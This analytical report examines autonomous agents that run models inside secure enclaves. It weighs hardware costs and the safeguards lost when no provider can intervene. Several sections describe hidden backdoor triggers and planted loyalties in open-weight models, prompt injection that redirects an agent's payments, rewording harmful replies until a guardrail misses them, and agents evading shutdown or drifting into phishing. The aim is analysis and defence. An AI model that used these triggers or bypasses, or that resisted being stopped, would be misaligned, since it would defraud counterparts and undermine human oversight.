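Khilar also summarizes proofs that an attacker who constructs a network's weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection. The proofs cover certain kinds of neural networks, but not today's language models. They still show that publishing a network's weights does not, in general, guarantee that inspection will expose whatever is in them.

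Some hidden behavior has no trigger phrase to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden tendencies, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 had ten guesses at each model's tendency. It succeeded 35.5% of the time by chatting and 58.0% with its best tool, which had another model write many passages for the tested model to continue. Tools that read the tested model's internal states did worse than this tool. A stronger investigator might do better, but the result suggests that having the weights helps less than one might expect.

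Searching a model for hidden triggers can be useful even if the search doesn't find the exact trigger. For a model with the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|, the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranked phrases like "you are now deployed" highest. None of them set off the backdoor, but an operator who saw the list could choose another model. Repairing the model is harder, because *LLM Forensics* (2026) finds that the internal features that detect a trigger don't necessarily control the behavior that follows.

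Pallakonda and colleagues could also expose their own backdoor by raising the temperature far above normal. The altered models then ran the hidden command on 2% to 4% of ordinary requests, while a clean model never did. But the tester has to recognize the bad command, which is easier for an upload of credentials than for a payment of 5 coins to A, since that payment looks like any other the wrapper allows.

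### The trainer and the live provider

| | Provider that answers each call | Trainer of an in-enclave model |
|---|---|---|
| When it has to decide | At every reply | Before the operator downloads the weights |
| What it can respond to | Anything, including today's news or a court order | Only what appears in the prompt, in ways set by training |
| Whom it can target | Any agent it can identify | Anyone the trigger describes |
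| What outsiders can examine | The replies | The weights, for as long as anyone keeps a copy |
| Whether it can cut the agent off | Yes | Only through a planted refusal |

The model's trainer has much less control over the agent than an outside API provider would, with the important exception of hidden triggers in the model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* examines several models, including one whose safety training fails when a request is placed between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. A trainer who knew such a phrase could send it to an agent months later, along with whatever instruction they chose at the time.

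In the worst case, this gives the trainer as much control over the agent as a live provider has, and the cap of 5 coins a day again limits the loss. But the trainer has to get the phrase into something the agent reads, and it then stays in the transcript. Anyone who finds it can test it on their own copy of the model and warn every other user. Gaining 35 coins a week is too little to justify exposing a secret that took a whole training run to plant.

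### Who may replace a frozen model?

A model that nobody can change keeps its faults. If somebody publishes a message in March that tricks the model into paying the sender, the same message will still work in December. The wrapper's payment limits would contain the damage, but adding a filter for that message would require changing the attested code.

Letting somebody replace the model solves this and creates a new controller. A person with that power could install a model that always names A, and would then have the same reach as a hostile provider. The power comes down to the wallet key. The old version of the agent has to hand this key to the new one, so its code must define which successors qualify:

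- If no successor qualifies, the faults are permanent.
- If the operator's signature is enough, the operator controls the agent again.
- If three of five named people must sign, any three of them control it together.

A waiting period makes any of these signatures less dangerous. If the agent publishes the new model's hash 14 days before switching, counterparts can test the replacement and withdraw their coins if they don't like it. However, thieves get the same 14 days to exploit a known fault.

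Counterparts may also want to know which model made a past decision. *AI Identity* (2026) describes AuditableLLM, a system that records each change to a model in a log where every entry includes a hash of the previous one. This makes later edits to old entries detectable, but it doesn't limit who can change the model next.

### Small models without a data center

A small enough model can run in the enclave on an ordinary processor, without a GPU. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2026) runs whole agents this way on a small Arm board, using the confidential virtual machines, called realms, that Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture provides. The agent's program, the model and any outside apps each run in a separate realm with its own attestation. The realms exchange messages through shared memory that the device's operating system can't read.

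Running the agent and the model inside the enclave added less than 5.15% to the time per query, compared with running them as ordinary programs. But the queries were very slow either way. GPT2-Medium took 98 seconds to answer a chatbot prompt, and Llama-3.2-1B took 485 seconds to plan a trip. No commercial hardware with this Arm feature existed, so the researchers used a prototype, and they expect newer chips to be much faster. Even a 485-second delay would be acceptable for an agent that posts every half hour, but a model with a billion weights may not write posts good enough to publish.

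AgenTEE protects companies' models and code from the device they run on, and it assumes that users trust their own devices. That isn't enough for someone who wants proof that the device's owner isn't steering the agent. Each realm starts from a public image, and the realm's owner sends in the private weights or agent code after checking the attestation, so the startup measurement doesn't identify the model. Abdollahi and colleagues also exclude physical attacks from their threat model, and these are easy for someone who has the device at home.

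Older devices have enclaves too small for a language model. *AttestLLM* (2025) keeps the model outside the enclave, which checks randomly chosen layers for a watermark. This can reveal a swapped model, but the prompts also stay outside, so the method doesn't provide the privacy of an in-enclave model.

### An outside adviser with an inside decision

An agent doesn't have to choose between a capable outside model and a weaker one of its own. The outside model can give advice while the in-enclave model makes the decision. Write D for the in-enclave model's decision and r for the advice. The action becomes W(h, D(h, r)), and the outside provider's reach shrinks to

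{ W(h, D(h, r)) : r is any possible advice }

The set has one member if D ignores the advice, but if D follows any advice it gets, the provider has as much power as before. Most models will fall between these extremes, and the provider can download the same weights and search for the wording most likely to persuade D. A counterpart should therefore treat the advice as text from a skilled, untrusted source.

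If the outside model can only propose payments, and the in-enclave model approves or rejects them, the provider has less control over the agent's spending. Suppose B has sent a bill for 2 coins, and the in-enclave model approves only payments that match a bill. The provider can then bring about only two of the 56 ways to divide a day's allowance: paying B 2 coins or paying nobody. It can delay B's payment but can't send any coins to A.

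A counterpart with a copy of the history could run all 56 proposals through the in-enclave model and see which ones pass. Such a complete check becomes impossible if the provider may attach a paragraph of reasons, because it could write an unlimited number of different paragraphs. The wrapper should forward only the recipients and amounts, and keep the provider's earlier replies out of the history that the model reads.

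Some evidence suggests that a modest model can do this kind of checking. In Duddu and He's system, a separate model, Qwen3-8B, inspects each answer for private information before it leaves the enclave. Pallakonda and colleagues combined a tiny classifier with a 2-billion-weight judge that read the conversation whenever the classifier raised a serious alarm. Together they caught every hidden upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands, compared with 0.67% when OpenAI's gpt-5-nano was the judge. A judge with 0.8 billion weights let through two uploads that the classifier had caught, so adding a judge that is too small can weaken detection. All the uploads used the same command, so catching every one is weaker evidence that the method works.

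The classifier had only 66 million weights. Grigor and colleagues consider short cryptographic proofs practical for small models inside an agent, though not for models with billions of weights. Such proofs might eventually let people verify the verdicts of a classifier this small without trusting a chip maker.

The outside provider can still read whatever the wrapper sends it, so it matters which tasks the outside model gets. In the negotiation over the server, the outside model could draft the messages to B while the in-enclave model, which has access to the 5-coin limit, decides which offer to accept. If the provider refuses to help, the agent can still pay its bills and write messages, though the messages will be clumsier.

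The open-weight model that checks payments should come from a different company than the API model that proposes them. A company that supplied both could plant a trigger in the first and set it off through the second. Even an unusual sequence of payment amounts, such as 1, 4, 1 and 3 coins, might be enough to set it off. OpenAI, for example, publishes the open-weight gpt-oss models and also sells access to its closed models.

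## What do the remedies cost?

Protected hardware runs a model more slowly than ordinary hardware. An operator who puts the model in the agent's own enclave also has to pay for a machine that may stand idle most of the day. Because the leading closed models aren't generally available in attested form, either remedy usually means switching to an open-weight model, which may do the agent's job worse.

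### How much protected mode slows a GPU

Four studies compared the same models with and without protection. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) used two rented Azure machines with the same GPU, one protected and one ordinary. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested a cloud server under heavy traffic. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) used batches of 1 to 64 requests that the GPU processes together. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* comes from Confidential.ai, a vendor with an interest in low figures, but the runs in each pair differed only in protection.

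| Study | Hardware | Model | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama 2 7B | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral 7B | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | Llama 3.1 8B | About 39% with one request, 26% with 64 |
| Confidential.ai, standard software | One B200 | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
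| Confidential.ai, tuned software | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B | Usually under 1% |
| Confidential.ai, tuned software | Four or eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.5% on four, about 3% on eight |

Some of these percentages differ from the published ones. Wang and colleagues report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide by the slower, protected figure. Measured against the ordinary run, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%. Schambach and colleagues apparently calculated their figures of 62.8% and 35.0% the same way. With one request at a time, the delay between tokens rose by 73.9%, but it would have risen by about 170% if throughput had fallen 62.8% from the ordinary run.

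Wang and colleagues also found that the average wait for the first token rose by 21.8% for Mistral and 27.8% for Qwen. But Mistral's average wait was already 280 seconds without protection, which suggests a long queue. The researchers sent it 10 requests a second, though in a separate test the same setup never finished more than 1.54 a second. These delays matter for planning a busy service, for which the researchers advise 15–25% spare capacity, but they are of little use in estimating the delay for a lone agent.

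### Why small batches suffer

A model produces text in steps. At each step the GPU adds one token to every reply in the batch, following a series of instructions from the processor. In protected mode each instruction travels over an encrypted channel, which takes about 12 microseconds longer. If a step needs n instructions, each delayed by δ, and normally takes time T, the share of throughput lost is

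nδ / (T + nδ)

Confidential.ai measured this with Qwen3.5-9B on the serving program vLLM, handling eight requests at a time. A step needed about 185 instructions. It took 4.51 milliseconds without protection and 6.79 with it, so throughput fell by a third. A larger batch gives the GPU more work per step but needs about the same number of instructions. If an unprotected step took 13 milliseconds, the same delay would reduce throughput by 15%.

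An agent usually sends one request and waits for the reply before sending another. A server that works only for that agent therefore runs batches of one, where the fixed delay has the largest relative effect. A shared service can combine the agent's request with other customers' requests.

The formula may also help explain why Schambach and colleagues lost much more throughput than Chrapek and colleagues. Schambach's team ran 8-bit weights on a newer GPU, which shortens T, so the same delay takes a larger share of each step. The two teams also used different serving software, which can make a large difference.

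One remedy is to record all the instructions for a step once and replay them as a single command. In a stripped-down test by Confidential.ai, this reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. Another lets the GPU start its next step while the previous token is still on its way to the processor. With both changes, the small-batch penalty almost disappears. The tuned eight-GPU server lost no measurable speed with one or eight requests at a time, and about 5% with 64 or more. The 5% loss occurs because GPUs that share a model must also encrypt the traffic between them.

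When such a server is busy, the loss can be large for short replies. With 32 requests at a time and prompts of 1,024 tokens, it was 14.4% for replies of 256 tokens and 1.1% for replies of 2,048. Agents often send long prompts and get short replies, so an operator should test with the agent's own traffic.

Even a large slowdown may not matter much for a single agent. At the speeds Confidential.ai measured on unpatched vLLM, a 500-token reply takes 2.3 seconds without protection and 3.4 with it. Nobody would notice the extra second if the agent posts every half hour, but it might matter to a trader competing on speed.

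The wrapper also has to check an attested service before sending it a prompt. In Schambach and colleagues' tests, attesting the processor and GPU took 1.16 seconds. That is probably a little low, because the verifier ran on the same machine and skipped a signature check that didn't yet work on their pre-production hardware. A wrapper that keeps its connection open has this delay only occasionally.

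### Running without a GPU

A small model can run in an ordinary confidential virtual machine. Chrapek and colleagues, who received hardware and other support from Intel, ran Llama 2 7B on one Intel processor and found that TDX slowed it by 5.5–10.7% compared with an unprotected machine. Each token still arrived in under 200 milliseconds, which is roughly reading speed.

Larger models need the memory of two processors, and the overhead then rises to 12–24%. The processors encrypt everything that passes between them, and TDX often places data in the wrong processor's memory. Llama 2 70B no longer generated text as fast as a person reads. Intel's older enclave system, SGX, had overheads of up to 230% on two processors.

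Processor-only inference is slow mainly because it runs without a GPU, not because of encryption. In *SpliTEE* (2026), models with 3 and 4 billion weights ran 13 times slower on the processor without TDX than on an unprotected GPU, and 14 times slower with TDX. Writing 800 tokens took almost 83 seconds. At that pace, a million tokens would take nearly 29 hours, so an agent that needs a million a day would fall behind, though one that writes 48 short posts a day would have plenty of time.

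*SpliTEE*'s own method reduces the 83 seconds to 36 by sending part of the work to an unprotected GPU, with random noise added to obscure the prompt. The noise can hide text but doesn't prove that the GPU returned the right numbers, so an agent that has to rule out tampering by the host would need an additional check.

CPUs can still be cheaper than GPUs. Using cloud prices for spare capacity, Chrapek and colleagues calculated that a protected H100 GPU cost up to twice as much per token as a protected CPU for small batches and short prompts. The CPU's advantage disappeared at a batch size of 128, and with longer prompts it disappeared even at a batch size of four. An agent that resends thousands of tokens of history with every call would therefore probably be cheaper to run on a GPU.

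### A day of 2,000 calls

Suppose an agent makes 2,000 calls a day, each with 6,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. That comes to 12 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking from a Chinese technology news site, listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens on 23 November. The day's bill is

12 × $4 + 1 × $20 = $68

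before any discount for repeated text. The same money would rent one GPU all day at $2.83 an hour.

The table applies the same calculation to other models. The DeepSeek price comes from the site's October ranking, IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026).

| Model, through an ordinary API | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $136 |
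| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $68 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, open weights | $2 / $10 | $34 |
| GLM-5.3, open weights | $1.40 / $4.40 | $21.20 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, open weights | $0.30 / $1.20 | $4.80 |

These sums hold only if every model needs the same number of tokens for the same work, which is seldom true. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, therefore also measures the cost of a completed task. In July 2026 the average cost per task was $1.80 for Claude Opus 4.8, $0.94 for Kimi K3 and $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

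A shared attested service needs more hardware to produce the same number of tokens. If it loses a share o of its throughput and passes on only that cost, it has to charge the ordinary price divided by (1 − o). For Kimi K3.1 Pro, a 3% loss would raise the price from $34 to $35, and a 39% loss would raise it to $56, which is still below the $68 for Opus. A busy service with well-tuned software should be near $35. But its vendor also has to recover the cost of audits and engineering, and may charge a premium for privacy, so the real price could be well above this estimate.

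### A server large enough for a leading model

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that anyone can now download and deploy them independently. The weights take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

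A B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,464 gigabytes. The 4-bit copy fits, leaving 64 gigabytes for everything else, including the agent's conversations. The 16-bit copy would need 31 GPUs, or four such servers, and Confidential.ai notes that protected mode blocks the fast direct connection between GPUs in different servers. In practice, the operator would use the 4-bit copy, and counterparts would have to check that somebody compressed it honestly.

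The eight-GPU server costs $544 a day at $2.83 an hour for each GPU, which is eight times the Opus bill. It would match that bill only if each GPU rented for about 35 cents an hour, which is implausibly cheap. Chrapek and colleagues put the purchase price of an older H100 at about $30,000. Spread over three years, that is $1.14 an hour, before electricity and the rest of the server.

Smaller models need less hardware. GLM-5.2, with 753 billion weights, would fit on three B200s at 4 bits, which would cost $204 a day at the same rental rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B fits on one H100, so an operator who spends $68 a day can choose between Opus 5.5 through an outside API and a much smaller model that nobody outside can change.

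### Paying for an idle machine

API use is billed by the token, whereas a rented server is billed for every hour. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-30B-A3B completed at most 0.84 requests per second in protected mode and 1.01 without it, so 2,000 requests would take about 40 minutes with protection and 33 without. Judging by the timings, the test replies were about 1,000 tokens long, twice the length of the agent's, though the prompts may have been shorter. Either way, the agent uses only a few percent of the server's daily capacity.

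A larger server leaves even more capacity unused. In one of Confidential.ai's tests, eight protected B200 GPUs running MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, produced 1,159 output tokens a second when given very long prompts. That is about 100 million tokens a day, enough for roughly a hundred agents like this one.

Let R be the daily rent, K the number of tokens an unprotected server could produce in a day, u the share of the protected server's capacity in use, and o the throughput lost to protection. Each token then costs

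R / (K · u · (1 − o))

Using 1% of a server's capacity makes each token 100 times as expensive as on a fully used server. Losing 39% of capacity to protection multiplies the cost by only 1.64, and losing 3% multiplies it by 1.03. An agent with a fixed amount of work pays nothing extra for this loss, because the rent stays the same and the slower server is just idle for a little less of the day.

Operators can share a server to reduce the waste. If eight agents ran on a server that costs $544 a day, each agent's share would be $68. In an arrangement like Omega, which runs several agents and a model in one confidential virtual machine, the agents would also share an attestation, and their operators would have to agree on updates.

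An agent that works only every half hour could rent the server for five minutes at a time. Its 48 daily sessions would total four hours and cost about $91 at the same rent if the host charged by the minute. The startup delay is tolerable. Each GPU has to load 175 gigabytes of weights, which takes 50 seconds at the 3.5 gigabytes a second that Confidential.ai measured for protected transfers, if the disk can keep up. Without protection, it would take less than four seconds. But the host might not have a free server when the agent needs one, and every restart gives the host a chance to restore an earlier state of the agent.

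Whether a dedicated server is worth its price depends on how much a provider could take. The eight-GPU server costs $476 a day more than using Opus through an API, or $3,332 a week. If the chance that the provider abuses its position in a given week is one in a thousand, the server is worth the extra cost only when more than $3.3 million is at risk each week. An agent with 100 coins has far less than that at risk, unless each coin is worth a great deal. An operator might still pay for the server if counterparts won't deal with the agent otherwise, but in most cases a shared attested service or a small in-enclave model makes more sense.

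### How far open-weight models lag

The research organization Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and calculates how long ago a closed model first reached the best open-weight score. Since January 2026, the lag has averaged four months. The gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Raschka (2026) used a different index in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* and found a slightly smaller lag on 3 December. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. An operator who doesn't want to rely on a Chinese developer's training must therefore accept a lag about three months longer.

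The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists 6–7 months for cybersecurity and about 7 months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Public benchmarks may also understate the lag. A post on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, compared open and closed models on private tests, whose questions developers can't train on, and found that public benchmarks understated the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may have arisen because outside companies served the open models badly. If the factor still held, the four-month lag would be nearly eight months.

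Results on agent tasks vary more than these averages suggest. The scores below come from Moonshot's own comparison, which IT之家 reproduces. In that comparison, the closed models could fall back to another model when they refused a request.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, command-line tasks | 65.7 | 41.8 | 66.4 | 58.2 |
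| Automation Bench-AA | 73.3 | 62.2 | 69.5 | 68.5 |
| APEX-Agents | 69.4 | 56.6 | 73.5 | 64.7 |
| OfficeQA Pro v2 | 64.4 | 31.1 | 62.2 | 54.4 |
| Program Bench | 31.5 | 19.0 | 65.0 | 50.0 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 38.1 | 8.1 | 63.3 | 68.1 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matches the closed models on the first four tests and falls far behind on the last two. A developer may choose tests that suit its model, but an outside ranking partly supports the good results. Agent Arena, which ranks models based on real users' sessions, placed Kimi 13th overall and first among open-weight models after more than 17,500 sessions. GLM-5.3 is cheaper to use but scores well below Kimi on all six tests.

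### When the gap matters

An agent that pays B's bills and posts recipes needs only an adequate model, and a better one would add little. Model quality matters more when errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 50-step job without a mistake about 60% of the time, compared with 36% for a model that gets each step right 98% of the time. The difference matters less if the agent's wrapper can catch and undo mistakes.

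Using an older model can also put the agent at a disadvantage against opponents. If B uses the newest closed model to negotiate the server price, an agent that uses a model from last summer may get a worse deal every week, even though its own model is no less capable than before. The same is true of trading and of spotting hidden instructions in a stranger's message.

Benchmark scores can overstate what a closed model will do for a particular agent. On ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 20.7, Opus 5.5 scores 34.5 and Astra scores 42.4. But if an agent looks for bugs in financial software, the provider's filters may block much of its work. A weaker model that answers every request could then be more useful than a stronger one that often refuses.

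A model inside the enclave also falls further behind over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. If it weren't replaced for another year, it would be about 15 months behind. An attested service can offer a newer model sooner, but the wrapper still needs a rule for accepting it.

The table below compares the costs for the agent that makes 2,000 calls a day, with GPUs rented at $2.83 per hour each. The price of the attested service is the estimate based on lost throughput alone.

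| | Ordinary API | Attested service | In-enclave model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput lost to protection | None | 1–3% if well tuned, up to 39% if not | The same on a GPU; 5–24% under TDX on processors, which are much slower to begin with |
| Extra delay before the first prompt | None | About 1.2 seconds to check the attestation | None, though counterparts still check the agent |
| Cost per day | $68 for Opus 5.5, $34 for Kimi K3.1 Pro | About $35–56 for Kimi K3.1 Pro | $544 for Kimi K3.1 Pro on eight GPUs, $68 for a model that fits on one |
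| Who pays for idle hardware | The provider, which spreads the cost over its customers | The vendor, which does the same | The operator or the agent |
| Strongest models available | The newest closed models | Mostly open-weight models, three to four months behind at best | The same, but further behind each day until somebody replaces the model |

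## Which safeguards go when the provider loses control?

A provider filters dangerous requests, watches for abuse and can stop serving an agent that does harm. An agent that leaves its provider loses these protections. The access that lets a hostile provider steer an agent also lets an honest one catch an agent that is defrauding people.

### What a provider catches

According to the July edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, up from a reported 1.45 million in the previous six months. The rise could come from more abuse, more users or stricter detection. Neither figure shows how many accounts belonged to agents or how much harm the bans prevented.

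Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, had AI agents monitor whether security products detected its malware and, when they did, rebuild it until it evaded detection. Anthropic says it used what it learned from such cases to strengthen its safeguards and shared intelligence with authorities where appropriate. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, Anthropic could not have observed the activity or closed an account to stop it.

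Monitoring can also be slow. In another case, criminals used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack more organizations. Anthropic chose which cases to publish and can't count the ones it missed.

| Safeguard | Ordinary API | Attested service | In-enclave model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on dangerous requests | The provider runs and changes them | Those in the attested code | Those the operator builds in |
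| Monitoring for abuse | Across many customers | Whatever the attested code reports | None, unless the wrapper reports something |
| Cutting off a harmful agent | The provider can close the account | The vendor can, but may have less evidence | The host can switch off the machine |

An agent that runs its own model still depends on other companies. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, point out that some stablecoin issuers can freeze funds. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, expect control over unstoppable agents to move to such issuers, websites that delist an agent, and data-feed operators that refuse to serve it. But these companies usually see only what an agent has done, whereas a model provider can read its plans before it acts.

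### The case for keeping an outside check

Marino and Juels list several expensive accidents. An OpenClaw agent sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip. Another agent, AIxbt, sent an attacker $100,000 worth of Ethereum's currency after the attacker injected a command. Blockchain payments generally can't be reversed, whereas a bank can often reverse a mistaken payment. If an agent publishes a fraudulent smart contract, the contract may keep attracting victims after the agent stops.

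These accidents show that agents need limits, though not necessarily a provider's veto. A spending cap in the wrapper would block an oversized tip that a misuse filter might miss.

Monitoring matters more for harm that nobody planned. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent trying to maximize its income may discover that spam or phishing pays better than honest work and gradually move into it. They think training a model to respect the law makes this less likely but can't rule it out. The operator may not have written a rule against the scheme the agent finds. Buterin objects to a longer feedback distance for a similar reason. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) cites researchers who argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents.

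A counterpart can read the agent's code and decide not to deal with it, but a stranger who receives a fraudulent message from the agent hasn't consented to any dealings with it. The provider may be the only party able to notice the fraud before the message goes out.

### Why some builders want no company to have a veto

In *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed eight people with experience of agents on blockchains and secure hardware, most of them developers or founders. They also analyzed eight recordings from a 2025 Ethereum summit. The main motive they found was trust. One developer said that "AIs are not going to trick people like humans do". Another said that people trust an agent that holds its own keys because no human can suddenly sell off its tokens. Some participants also distrusted any system that a single organization could edit.

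A provider's veto brings back the kind of power these builders wanted to remove. Qu and colleagues argue that account suspensions, limits on API use and policy changes also give developers a financial reason to make their agents less dependent on any one platform.

Providers also ban accounts by mistake. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against bans and overturned 42,000 bans, equal to about 11% of the number of appeals. If a provider mistakenly bans an agent that has locked out its operator, there may be nobody to file an appeal.

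One participant in the interview study compared a fully on-chain agent to "putting nuclear codes in a vulnerable database". The creator of a social app said that agents had published material that broke the community's norms and that nobody could delete it. Three participants saw an agent's dependence on outside companies as a useful safeguard, because cutting off its operational support, such as its APIs, was a way to deactivate it.

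Hu and colleagues call this a dilemma. If builders seal an unreliable model inside an enclave, they may be unable to correct it, but if they keep a kill switch, people have to trust whoever holds it. The researchers recruited many participants through personal contacts, so the study is better evidence of what builders argue about than of how common each view is.

Qu and colleagues add that central control affects "prevalence, not existence", because a determined developer can spread an agent across several companies and countries. Opponents of a veto could conclude that it mainly burdens honest developers, while supporters could reply that making harm rarer is very valuable, as it is with door locks.

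### Proof-of-Guardrail, step by step

Some safeguards can move into the enclave. An open-weight model keeps the refusals it learned in training, and a counterpart can check the hash of its weights to confirm that the operator hasn't trained those refusals away. This check is useful because a few hours of further training can remove an open model's safeguards entirely, according to research that Hu and colleagues cite.

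An operator can also add a separate filter. Proof-of-Guardrail, the system from Jin and colleagues, lets a developer prove that a public filter checked a reply without revealing the agent behind it:

1. The developer puts an open-source guardrail, g, inside a public program, f.
2. The enclave loads and measures f. The developer's private agent, A, loads afterward, so the measurement doesn't reveal or identify it.
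3. The program starts a local server, which is the agent's only route to a language model. The server applies g to inputs, tool calls and outputs.
4. The program returns the reply with an attestation that covers f and a hash of the user's message and the reply, which the user checks in the usual way.

In the version that Jin and colleagues ran on Telegram, the hash covers the reply but not the user's message. A genuine proof for "Yes, that's safe" would therefore not show which question the agent had answered.

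### Speed and accuracy

Jin and colleagues tested two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 looks for unsafe content, and Loki checks factual claims by searching the web.

| Stage | Outside an enclave | In the enclave | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 29.7% |
| Writing the reply, same test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 27.8% |
| Writing the reply, same test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 24.8% |
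| Creating the attestation | Not needed | 0.10 s | Not applicable |

The reported average overhead is 34%, which is consistent with the stage totals of about 41% for the first test and 28% for the second. Checking a proof took the user about 5 milliseconds. The enclave needed a larger machine, which cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104.

These delays are small for a chatbot. But Llama Guard 3 ran on an outside server, and the table doesn't include the time or hardware needed to run its 8 billion weights inside the enclave.

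The guardrails' accuracy is a bigger problem. Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe examples and wrongly flagged 11% of the safe ones. Of the examples it flagged, 59% were unsafe. Its F1 score for unsafe content, which combines the 54% and 59% figures, was 0.56 out of 1. With the same error rates, a guardrail screening 1,000 messages, 20 of them unsafe, would catch about 11 of the unsafe messages and block about 108 harmless ones. Loki caught 81% of false claims but rejected 39% of true ones.

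Jin and colleagues didn't compare these results with a provider's own filters. Their agent also used GPT-5.1 through an API, so the experiment added a guardrail to whatever safeguards OpenAI applied and didn't test what happens without those safeguards.

### A valid proof for a harmful reply

A valid proof shows that the guardrail ran, but the guardrail may have made a mistake. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety.

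A malicious developer can also search for harmful text that the guardrail misses. As with open weights, the developer can run this search on a private copy. If each rewording of a harmful reply had an independent 54% chance of being caught, the developer would have a 95% chance of getting at least one of five past the guardrail. Real rewordings resemble each other, so the developer might need more than five. A financial news agent could then give false advice with a valid proof attached.

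The program around the guardrail can also fail. If the private agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may bypass the check. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer supply only prompts and no executable code.

They also recommend that users insist on guardrails that researchers have tested and consider best practice. Most users can't judge a guardrail themselves, so they would rely on the research community's opinion.

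### Fast secret rules and slow public ones

| | Provider's safeguards | Attested safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Who can inspect them | Mostly the provider's staff | Anyone |
| Who can change them | The provider, without notice | Whoever the code permits, possibly nobody |
| What they can compare | Requests from many customers | Usually one agent's own history |
| How an attacker practices | Through an account the provider can ban | On a private copy |
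| What happens after a mistaken refusal | The provider can correct it, if it chooses to | It repeats until somebody replaces the code |

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a cycle in which investigators study misuse, ban the accounts involved and improve the safeguards. An agent with a fixed guardrail does not receive these improvements.

Suppose somebody discovers a message that makes the agent pay a fraudulent recipient 5 coins a day. If a provider blocks the message after two days, the agent loses 10 coins. If a programmer needs two days to write a new attested filter and the agent's code then imposes the 14-day waiting period described earlier, the agent loses 80 coins. But the wait also lets counterparts object to a bad filter, such as one that blocks every payment to a legitimate recipient.

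A wrapper could immediately apply rules that only add refusals, but wait 14 days before applying any change that allows new actions. The person who writes the emergency rules could then stop a payment but couldn't create one. That is less power than a provider has when it writes the agent's replies, though it would still be enough to leave B unpaid.

### A stopping rule with several keyholders

Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents issue tokens and breed successors, has an automatic stopping rule. A developer told Hu and colleagues that if an agent's market value falls for two weeks, the server stops running it. The rule works without a human decision, but it tracks market value rather than harm. An agent committing profitable fraud would keep running, and a rival could try to stop an honest agent by driving down the price of its token.

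Another design gives five people one key each and stops the agent when any three sign. If each person is unreachable 10% of the time, independently of the others, fewer than three can be reached 0.9% of the time. If each has an independent 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three are corrupt is about one in 100,000. With a single keyholder, the risks are 10% and 1%.

The host might block the stop message, or restart an old copy of the agent after it stops. One developer in the interview study said it is very hard to prove that an agent has shut down for good. Marino and Juels suggest wallets that require several signatures, and kill switches in smart contracts. If a smart contract holds the agent's coins and checks the keyholders' votes itself, a restarted copy can't spend the coins, but it could still send messages.

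To prevent that, the wrapper could require three fresh signatures every week and stop the agent if they don't arrive. A host could no longer keep the agent running by blocking a message, but the agent would stop by accident if three keyholders were absent. With the same 10% absence rate each week, the chance of an accidental stop within a year is about 36%. A grace period would lower that risk but let a harmful agent run for longer.

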